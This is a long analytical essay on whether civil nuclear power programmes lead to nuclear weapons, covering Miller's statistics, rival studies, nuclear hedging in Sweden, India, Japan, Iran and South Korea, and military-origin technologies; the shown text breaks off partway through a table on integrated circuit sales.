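In Miller's study, a country has a nuclear energy programme if it is operating or building at least one power reactor. It pursues weapons if it takes important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. Merely considering a bomb does not count. Miller takes the dates of pursuit from a list by Christopher Way, another political scientist.

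Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. That count is slightly inflated, because seven, including Ukraine and Slovakia, inherited their reactors when a larger country broke up, and four, including Austria and Cuba, never operated one. But the other 17 include Japan, West Germany, Finland and Sweden, which had dangerous neighbours and the skills to build a bomb.

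Seventeen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme during the pursuit, but the energy programme came first in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons, and historians disagree about whether it wanted a bomb. Iran is also a doubtful case, since work on its reactor had stopped by the time its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq.

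The sequence of events is good evidence about motive. If a country ordered a reactor after deciding to seek a bomb, the reactor can't have caused that decision. It could still have provided the means to build the bomb or cover for the work, but the sequence is much weaker evidence about whether it did.

Counting countries also doesn't compare them with countries that had no reactors. To make that comparison, Miller used country-years, with one observation per country for each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries left the data while they were pursuing weapons and returned if they gave up. For each time a country began pursuing weapons, Miller used the reactors it had the year before, so that reactors built after the decision would not look like a cause of it. The table gives the results under two definitions of an energy programme. The numbers of starts are calculated from the published rates.

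| Definition | Had a programme? | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | Yes | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| Reactor operating | No | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | Yes | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | No | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme under the first definition, but about two and a half times as likely under the second.

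WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, accuses Miller of basing the conclusion on the more convenient result. The group is right that the second definition is better, because a country that is building a reactor is already training staff and buying equipment. But it wrongly calls the higher rate statistically significant. The p-value was 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, while researchers usually require one in twenty.

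### Why 15 cases cannot settle the question

A rate more than twice as high sounds decisive, but it rests on four weapons programmes. Suppose that nuclear power has no effect. The 15 starts would then fall at random across the 6,198 country-years, and each would have a 780 in 6,198 chance, or 12.6 per cent, of falling in a country with an energy programme. On average about two would. The chance of four or more is

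1 − Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.126^*k* × 0.874^(15 − *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* starts out of 15. It comes to 11 per cent.

If an energy programme doubled the yearly risk, then by the same calculation each start would have a 22 per cent chance of occurring in a country with an energy programme.

| Starts in countries with an energy programme, out of 15 | Chance of at least this many if there is no effect | Chance of at least this many if the risk doubles |
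|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 68% |
| 4 | 11% | 44% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |

Five starts would have passed the usual significance test and four did not, so the result depended on a single country. A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that even if nuclear power doubled the risk, five or more starts would occur only 23 per cent of the time, so a study of this size would miss a real doubling about three times in four. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly a hundred weapons programmes. Adding later years does not help, because Way's list has no new programmes between 2001 and 2009.

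A result that fails the test is therefore poor evidence that there is no effect. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.8 to 7.9, or from a slight reduction in risk to a nearly eightfold increase. Seeing exactly four starts is 2.7 times as likely if the risk doubles as if it stays the same. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, and looked only at these counts, should end up about 73 per cent confident that the risk doubles.

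The first definition is even less informative because it relies on Argentina alone. Its range goes from about a tenth of the risk to five times.

Even the small gap between 0.20 and 0.51 per cent a year would mean about one extra weapons programme every 13 years across the 24 unarmed UN members that now have power reactors. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to governments but would be very hard to detect statistically.

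### Adjusting for industry and wealth

Wealth and industry could confound these rates too, since both make a bomb easier to build with or without reactors. Miller adjusted for them with logistic regression, using three measures of an energy programme: whether a country had a reactor operating or under construction, whether it had one operating, and how many it had operating. Miller tested each measure in three models. The first controlled only for the passage of time, the second added industrial capacity and income per head, and the third added political and security factors, including rivalries, recent military disputes and alliances with nuclear powers.

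The effect was not distinguishable from zero at the 95 per cent level in any of the nine models, and seven estimates were negative. The two positive estimates used the broader definition. In the simplest model, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7. When industrial capacity and income were added, this fell to 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

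Much of the raw difference therefore probably reflects industrial strength. The result is also fragile. When Miller removed Iran from the simplest model, the multiplier fell from 2.7 to 2.1 and the p-value rose to 0.26. Adding the other characteristics one at a time, in 24 further models, produced only one significant positive result, which disappeared when industrial capacity was included.

Miller deliberately did not control for some factors that a critic might expect, such as the number of nuclear engineers and foreign nuclear aid, because a power programme may lead to weapons by increasing them. Controlling for them would hide any such effect, a mistake statisticians call post-treatment bias. Leaving them out gave the study the best chance of finding the traditionally feared link between nuclear power and weapons, and adding some of them did not change the results much.

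Miller argues that the small numbers of cases would be worrying if the estimates were large and positive but uncertain, whereas most were small and negative. But six of the seven negative estimates come from measures based on operating reactors, for which Argentina was the only country that could have provided evidence of a positive effect. These six estimates are therefore close to being one observation repeated six times. The regressions make a very large effect of nuclear power unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

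### Whether power programmes help countries finish a bomb

Of the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954, seven succeeded. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). The success rates were 44 and 38 per cent, but there are too few cases for the difference to be meaningful.

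North Korea is hard to classify. Work on its American-backed power reactors lasted only from 2002 to 2003, well before its first nuclear test in 2006, so Miller counts it as having no energy programme. Counting it as having one changes the success rates to 50 and 29 per cent. But under either of two rival lists of weapons programmes, countries with nuclear power have at most a slight advantage, or even a disadvantage.

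WISE International would also reclassify Australia and Iraq, since both showed a real or pretended interest in power reactors while they pursued weapons. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi weapons scientist, said that Iraq decided in 1973 to obtain a research reactor and a reprocessing plant under cover of preparing for nuclear power. Reclassifying the two would strengthen the link between nuclear power and attempts to get weapons, since 12 of the 17 countries would then have pursued weapons alongside an energy programme. It would also weaken the link with success, because neither Australia nor Iraq got a bomb. The success rate with a programme would fall to 36 per cent, and the rate without one would rise to 50 per cent.

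Political cover does not explain that combination well, since cover ought to help countries finish a weapons programme. Miller's two obstacles might explain why it does not, and the study tests the first using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already compared these assessments with what later became known.

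| | Energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
| Assessments that overestimated it | 48% | 15% |
| Years in which the country faced US sanctions over its weapons programme | 29% | 9% |

American analysts were far less likely to underestimate a weapons programme in a country with power reactors, but they were hardly more accurate, because they overestimated nearly half the time. Their added suspicion may be enough for Miller's argument, since a government can impose sanctions based on an exaggerated report. The sample of assessments could also be skewed, because officials choose which ones to declassify and may prefer to keep their failures secret.

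### Studies that do find a link

Several researchers have found that civil nuclear help spreads weapons, but none of them measured that help by power stations alone. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann found this even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

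This seems to contradict Miller directly, but agreements to supply power reactors often produce no reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but had not begun to build a station by 2003. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as pursuing weapons without an energy programme. Much of the disagreement may come from these five, which Fuhrmann counts as recipients of civil help and Miller counts as countries without nuclear power.

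Contacts with foreign nuclear industries may have given these governments skills and encouraged them to seek a bomb, as Fuhrmann believes. Or the governments may have wanted a bomb first and signed the agreements to get help with it. Hamza's account supports the second explanation in Iraq's case. Either way, a government's interest in nuclear power may be a better warning sign than an actual power station.

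The 2,000 agreements give a much finer measure of which countries received help, but the number of weapons programmes to explain is still small, at fewer than twenty.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, in the same journal, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig's earlier paper, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), points to a much narrower kind of help. He studied "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Research and power reactors do not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine that acquired nuclear weapons by 2000.

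After adjusting for wealth, industry and security, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance multiplied a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by about eight. The 95 per cent range, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 2 to 28 times. The range is wide because this study also has few cases, but the effect is large enough to detect.

Suppliers choose whom to help, and a country that badly wants a bomb will look harder for such help. Pakistan, for example, had already decided to seek a bomb when French help with reprocessing began in 1974. Kroenig partly dealt with this by looking only at the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes. Among them, assistance still multiplied the risk by about four, although the uncertainty range now starts just above one. The effect was even larger in a comparison between countries that received help and the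 most similar countries that did not. Neither method can measure how much each government wanted a bomb.

The definition of sensitive assistance is also debatable. The historian Wellerstein, reviewing Kroenig's later book, points out that the definition excludes Britain's part in the wartime Manhattan Project, although the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. Including Britain would strengthen the finding, since four of the nine countries would then have had help.

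In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA related to the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek weapons.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) scored each country's latent capacity to make a bomb by counting its domestic resources: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear specialists, experts in electronics and explosives, and the ability to produce nitric acid and enough electricity. Countries with higher scores were more likely to have weapons programmes or weapons. A nuclear power programme would raise the score by adding nuclear specialists and electricity, but a country with a strong chemical industry and no reactors could also score well.

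| Study | What it measures | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | Seeking and acquiring weapons | No clear effect |
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear agreements | Seeking and acquiring weapons | More likely |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | Acquiring weapons | About 8 times the risk |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid on the fuel cycle | Seeking weapons | More likely |
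| Jo and Gartzke | Latent capacity | Having a weapons programme or weapons | More likely |

These findings are more compatible than they look. All five studies acknowledge that technical ability matters, and industrial capacity is a strong predictor in both Miller's and Kroenig's work. The evidence is most convincing for enrichment and reprocessing. A power station that runs on imported fuel, with no reprocessing plant, gives a country much less of that ability.

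The types of help overlap. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, and justified this by pointing to their plans for nuclear power. The United States wholly or partly blocked the sales, or secured tighter safeguards. If it had not, nuclear power might well show up in the statistics as a cause of weapons programmes.

Miller has a political explanation for why agreements and IAEA aid seem riskier than power stations. A country that loses IAEA aid gives up little, whereas one that loses reactor fuel may face power cuts. Large programmes also attract more attention from intelligence agencies. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that some governments signed agreements and requested aid because they already wanted a bomb, and the statistics cannot distinguish between the two.

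### How far the obstacles still hold

If sanctions weaken the link between nuclear power and weapons, that link could strengthen when suppliers stop enforcing them. All four countries that acquired weapons alongside an energy programme avoided the full effect of sanctions. The United States imposed none on France. South Africa's leaders expected to remain under sanctions because of apartheid, whatever they did about nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington then waived them for other foreign policy reasons.

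WISE International also cites the later nuclear agreement between the United States and India, which reopened civil nuclear trade with a country that had tested weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan or South Korea might reasonably conclude that sanctions on an American ally would be mild and brief. The objection is strong because Miller's best evidence that the threat of sanctions works comes from Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, all friendly to the United States.

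The United States also sells fewer reactors than it used to. Of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, only four were American exports, and Russia had become the leading exporter. Miller argues that the United States can use trade, finance and military alliances as leverage instead. Broad economic sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although the United States abandoned it in 2018.

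Miller also wants the United States to win back reactor customers, so he opposes requiring every buyer to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, as the UAE did. He suggests that American diplomats could discourage those technologies more quietly. WISE calls this argument circular, because the United States would mainly use the leverage it gained from reactor sales to stop countries from acquiring those same technologies. The objection has some merit, especially because the evidence linking enrichment and reprocessing plants to proliferation is much stronger than the evidence linking power reactors to it.

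Counting only weapons programmes leaves out countries that stop just short of one. According to data from Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of those had nuclear energy programmes. Miller replies that a country without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war, and that several of these countries might have built one if they had not feared detection and sanctions. But the ability to build a bomb quickly may itself give a government some bargaining power, and a government can keep that ability for decades without being counted as having pursued weapons.

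## Countries that kept a weapons option through civil programmes

Miller's list of countries that never pursued nuclear weapons includes Sweden, although Swedish military scientists spent more than a decade studying how to build a bomb. The government never decided to build one, and a civil reactor programme helped it keep the option open.

Nuclear latency is an unarmed state's ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. Ariel Levite, an Israeli official and scholar who popularised the term "nuclear hedging" in the early 2000s, defined it as a policy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, an option to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. The Netherlands has latency because it hosts a large commercial enrichment plant at Almelo, but hardly anyone suspects it of hedging. A government with very little latency can also hedge if other states overestimate its capability.

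Researchers usually measure latency by a country's enrichment and reprocessing plants. Governments often estimate breakout time instead, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Breakout time doesn't include the further months or years it takes to build a working warhead.

Intention is hard to observe directly, so analysts look for work with no civil use, such as weapon design, or for material that a country's own reactors don't need. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang also asks what stops a government from building a bomb. "Insurance" hedgers such as Japan would reconsider their restraint if their ally abandoned them, while "hard" hedgers such as Sweden go further towards a bomb but lack the political agreement to finish it.

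### Sweden

In the 1950s Sweden planned to run heavy-water reactors on uranium from its own shale. It had a sound civil reason to want a domestic supply, because fuel imports had shrunk badly during the war. But these reactors also suited plutonium production, and AB Atomenergi, which the state and private industry had founded in 1947, worked with the military research institute on how a weapons programme might use them.

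Sweden's first power reactor, at Ågesta near Stockholm, started up in 1963. It supplied 55 megawatts of heat to a suburb and 10 megawatts of electricity. If it had made plutonium as efficiently as Calder Hall and run 70 per cent of the time, it could have produced roughly 15 kilograms a year, a small amount for the hundred or so warheads that officers had in mind. A larger reactor at Marviken, designed to be refuelled while running, would have been more useful to them.

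Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. From 1958 they allowed research on protection against nuclear weapons but not on building them, though in practice the protection research included a good deal of research on how to build them. Ministers called this keeping their "freedom of action".

Sweden's power companies did much to end the country's weapons option. The United States offered cheap enriched uranium for peaceful use only, and in 1965 a group of Swedish utilities ordered a light-water reactor at Oskarshamn. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and abandoned the Marviken reactor in 1970, before it ever ran. It eventually built 12 light-water power reactors.

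Relying on civil reactors had reduced the cost of Sweden's weapons option, but it also made that option depend on a reactor design that utilities did not want to buy. Political opposition and the cost of conventional forces would probably have stopped a Swedish bomb anyway. In 2012 Sweden sent its remaining separated plutonium, just over three kilograms, to the United States.

### India

India got its first weapons material from a research reactor. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor near Bombay, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained the right to inspect. Indian engineers made much of the fuel, which further reduced Canada's control.

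CIRUS produced no electricity. At the Calder Hall rate, and running 70 per cent of the time, it would have made about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly more than the IAEA's 8-kilogram accounting unit. India could extract this plutonium once it opened a reprocessing plant at the same site, Trombay, in 1964. Homi Bhabha, who led the atomic energy programme, justified the plant by citing a long-term plan for breeder reactors, which would eventually let India use its large thorium deposits as fuel.

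China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri soon allowed work on a nuclear explosive. Indian leaders then hesitated for years over the cost, the morality of the bomb and the chance of a security guarantee from the great powers. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would regard any explosion as a breach of the agreement. India exploded a device containing about 6 kilograms of plutonium on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful.

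India could make the material for a bomb almost a decade before it tested one. The test set back its civil nuclear power programme. Canada withdrew its help, leaving India to finish a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan alone, and exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. For most of the next three decades, India could buy very little nuclear technology abroad.

### Japan

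Japan has the largest stock of separated plutonium of any country without nuclear weapons, about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024. About 8.6 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. The stock in Japan alone is more than a thousand times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. The plutonium came from power reactors, so it is not the grade weapon designers prefer.

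Japan said it was reprocessing spent fuel to obtain plutonium for breeder reactors. It opened a reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977, despite President Jimmy Carter's attempt to stop it, and began building a much larger one at Rokkasho in 1993. The prototype breeder, Monju, leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again, and the government abandoned it in 2016. By 2024 Rokkasho's owner had postponed the plant's completion 27 times.

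Some Japanese officials and politicians have valued the military potential of the country's civil nuclear programme. An internal foreign ministry paper of 1969 recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, an opposition leader, said that Japan could make thousands of warheads from the plutonium at its power stations. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued that Japan should keep its reactors after the Fukushima accident because the ability to make a warhead quickly was a tacit deterrent.

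These remarks are good evidence that influential people saw the weapons option and wanted to keep it, but they don't establish that Japan reprocesses fuel for that reason. Aomori, the prefecture that hosts Rokkasho, accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would process it, and could demand that the fuel be removed if the project ended. Utilities with nearly full storage pools would then have to shut reactors down. Even a country with no interest in a bomb would therefore have a strong reason to keep postponing the plant rather than cancel it.

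Japan is also under close IAEA inspection, depends on the United States for its defence, and has a public that mostly opposes nuclear weapons. It has much more plutonium than a first arsenal would need, but it has not moved visibly closer to building one.

### Iran's power station and its enrichment plants

Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr has contributed little to the country's weapons capability. West German engineers began it in 1975 under the Shah, Iraq bombed the unfinished site in the 1980s, and Russia completed it. Russia supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back after use, so Iran does not need to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to run the station.

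Iran's weapons option came from enriching uranium, first at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002, and later at Fordow, under a mountain. Its first centrifuges used designs from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who helped build his country's bomb. Iran said it wanted fuel for power reactors. That claim is hard to disprove because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, and most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done when the uranium reaches reactor grade.

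Engineers measure that work in separative work units. If *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* the shares of uranium-235 in each, the work required is

*P* · V(*p*) + *W* · V(*w*) − *F* · V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

The figures below assume natural uranium as the feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.

| Enriched to | Work per kilogram of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
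|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 | 67% |
| 20% | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | 214 | 100% |

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Producing that much at weapon grade takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Enriching a large power reactor's annual 25 tonnes of fuel to 4 per cent takes about 130,000. A plant able to supply only about a twenty-fifth of one reactor's fuel would therefore be useless to an electricity company, but it could make enough material for a bomb every year.

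The 2015 agreement limited Iran to about 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz. Each did roughly one separative work unit of enrichment a year, which is why American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level that none of its power stations could use.

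By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. No other country that has promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons has produced such material.

Evidence about Iran's intentions was less clear. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003. In May 2025 the IAEA found clear evidence of past safeguards violations but none of a current illicit programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. One would expect enrichment to 60 per cent from a government preparing to build a bomb, but also from one trying to force other countries to negotiate.

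### The attacks and what inspectors know now

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. According to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), the strikes destroyed plants that prepare uranium for enrichment and damaged the three main enrichment sites. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that they put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

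Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, agreed on new inspection procedures in September and cancelled that agreement in November. On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to the IAEA, this war also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

Bushehr is nevertheless the only site inspectors have been able to visit since then. They went there in June 2026, and it was again the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's list of 22 declared facilities includes three units at Bushehr, and inspectors have not seen the other 19 in that time. Thirteen of the 22 escaped damage in June 2025.

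The IAEA says it does not know the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels that held some of it. In February 2021 Iran shut inspectors out of the workshops that make centrifuges, so they cannot count the machines either. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich, but anyone estimating its present breakout time has to guess at both its uranium stock and its number of centrifuges.

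Iran says it is "irrational" to expect routine inspections under continuing aggression, according to Iranian state media in PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The danger was real while bombs were falling, but it is a poor explanation for keeping inspectors out of undamaged laboratories during months of negotiation. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*.

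In June 2026, Iran and the United States agreed on a memorandum that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The uranium is still in dispute. In November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

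Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One member of parliament's security committee replied that senior officials had ruled this out and that Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, according to *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper *Veto*. This is one politician's opinion, but it closely matches the idea of nuclear hedging.

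### South Korea's submarines and enrichment

South Korea is trying to gain nuclear technology with American permission. At a summit in October 2025, President Donald Trump approved its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement the following month, the United States also supported a process towards South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Formal talks on these agreements began in June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026).

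On 6 November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a strategy to start work on nuclear submarines in 2027 and bring the first into service in the late 2030s. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that the country has not yet secured American fuel. It is seeking a separate military agreement to obtain the fuel and leaving its civil nuclear agreement with Washington unchanged.

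If the United States supplied finished fuel, the submarines would create much less latency than the fuel plants, because South Korea would gain experience with naval reactors but no means of making bomb material. The main worry would be inspection, because safeguards agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from normal checks while it is in a submarine. South Korea has opened talks with the IAEA on how to handle this, as Yonhap's *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports.

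An enrichment plant would matter much more, even if South Korea never built a submarine. The country has a civil case for one because it has a large reactor fleet and imports its enriched uranium. But many South Koreans tell pollsters that they want their own bomb, and in 2023 then-president Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in public. A former American official warned in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026) that such talk could complicate the negotiations. South Korea needs American consent for the technology, and any hint that it wants the technology for weapons makes that consent harder to get.

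### What the power stations contributed

Power reactors were central to the weapons option only in Sweden, and those reactors were of an unusual type that the country soon gave up.

| Country | Source of the weapons option | What power reactors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Heavy-water power reactors | Would have made the plutonium |
| India | Research reactor and reprocessing plant | A reason to reprocess |
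| Japan | Reprocessing, at home and abroad | Used fuel, and a reason to reprocess it |
| Iran | Enrichment plants | A reason to enrich |
| South Korea | None yet; enrichment under discussion | A reason to enrich |

In other countries, power stations helped keep a weapons option open mainly because governments could use them to justify a plant that could make bomb material. This justification was strongest in Japan, which had dozens of reactors to supply, and weakest in Iran, which had one reactor and a contract with Russia to fuel it.

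### Whether latency deters or invites attack

In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that a state without nuclear weapons can deter enemies through latency, the ability to build them. It can threaten to build them if attacked, threaten to retaliate with them later, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has them. Fuhrmann finds statistical and historical evidence that latency can deter enemies and bring influence, but can also provoke arms races and preventive attacks. The outcome depends largely on whether the state can convince others that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone.

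Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that a state is in the best position to bargain for concessions around the point where it is learning to make fissile material. It then has enough technology to make a threat to build a bomb credible, but not so much that it can no longer credibly promise not to build one.

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found little sign that latency brings the security benefits associated with nuclear weapons, and they stressed its costs, such as sanctions.

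A simple calculation shows where these views differ. Let *p* be the chance that a state builds a bomb if its enemy leaves it alone, *q* the chance that it does so after an attack, *B* the harm to the enemy from facing that bomb, and *C* the harm the enemy would suffer from attacking. An attack makes sense to the enemy if (*p* − *q*) × *B* is greater than *C*.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 10. With *p* at 40 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, an attack is worth 20, which is more than *C*. If the state hides its material and *q* rises to 35 per cent, the attack is worth only 5, which is less than *C*. If the enemy trusts the state, so that *p* is 5 per cent, there is almost nothing to gain from bombing. Latency tends to raise both *p* and *q*, so there is no general rule about whether it protects a country.

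Iran's case is hard to reconcile with the view that latency deters. Iran had gone further towards a weapon than any other unarmed member of the treaty, and its enemies bombed it twice in nine months. They attacked the second time even though they did not know where its uranium was and Iran might respond by building a bomb. Volpe's argument fits Iran better. Between February and May 2025 its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 275 to 409 kilograms, and by then few people in Israel or Washington would have believed a promise to stop.

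But other things had also changed. Iran enriched uranium for almost twenty years before anyone openly bombed its plants, although it suffered sabotage and the killing of its scientists. In late 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to threaten retaliation, and damaged Iran's air defences, so *C* fell sharply. Iran's latency may have helped to protect it earlier, but so may Hezbollah's rockets, and we cannot separate the two effects from one country's history.

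Japan has far more weapons-usable material than Iran and nobody has attacked it, but it also has an American alliance and no neighbour planning a preventive strike. Comparing the two therefore does not settle how the capacity to build a bomb affects the risk of attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when both countries were years from a bomb. Attackers seem to respond mainly to hostility and suspected intentions, and they have often preferred to strike before a country has much of that capacity.

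Iran's uranium has still given it something to bargain with. The June memorandum offered Iran sanctions relief in return for concessions that included diluting the stockpile. But the memorandum also provided for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, and Iran could have threatened the strait without enriching uranium.

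## Other technologies that began with military buyers

Military or space programmes were also the first large customers for microchips, automatic machine tools and jet airliners, yet few people now consider these part of the defence industry. Comparing them with nuclear power helps to show whether technologies that start with military buyers usually remain dependent on the military.

*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) makes the broadest case for the importance of military buyers. Ruttan, an American economist, studied six technologies that raised productivity across many industries: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space systems. He argued that private companies seldom wait ten or twenty years for a return. A military customer pays for the expensive early units, and manufacturers learn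 to make later ones more cheaply. Civil industry then adopts the result, a process called spin-off.

Ruttan thought most of these technologies would have arrived anyway, but later. He made an exception for nuclear power, which he said "would not have been developed at all". In his view, only the fear of a German bomb could have produced the Manhattan Project. Civil reactors then relied on enrichment plants the government had built for weapons.

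That claim goes too far, since Magnox and CANDU reactors needed no enriched fuel. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris filed patents on producing energy from a chain reaction in May 1939, before the war, so the idea of a civil reactor already existed, although nobody knows who would have paid to develop it. In a lecture the same year he made that claim, Ruttan said only that commercial development in each field would have been "substantially delayed", which is easier to defend.

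Ruttan also chose technologies that succeeded, so his cases can't show how often military spending fails to produce a useful technology. Higgs, in *New EH.Net book review by Bob Higgs*, objected that the military label on the subsidies was "almost incidental", because the amount of public money was what mattered. In principle a civil agency could have spent the same sums. But Ruttan's history suggests that Congress would rarely have let it, since federal programmes for civil technology outside health and agriculture have struggled to keep their funding.

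### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines many transistors on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce them the following year. The armed forces were meanwhile paying for other designs. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that the US Army spent $26 million on one such design between 1957 and 1963, and that the integrated circuit did not fit any of the military programmes.

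The government helped integrated circuits far more by buying them. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. These choices were risky, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, rejected integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers.

The sales figures below come from a table in a book edited by the economist Richard Nelson, as reproduced on the website History of Computer Communications. The average prices are from John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry.

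| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
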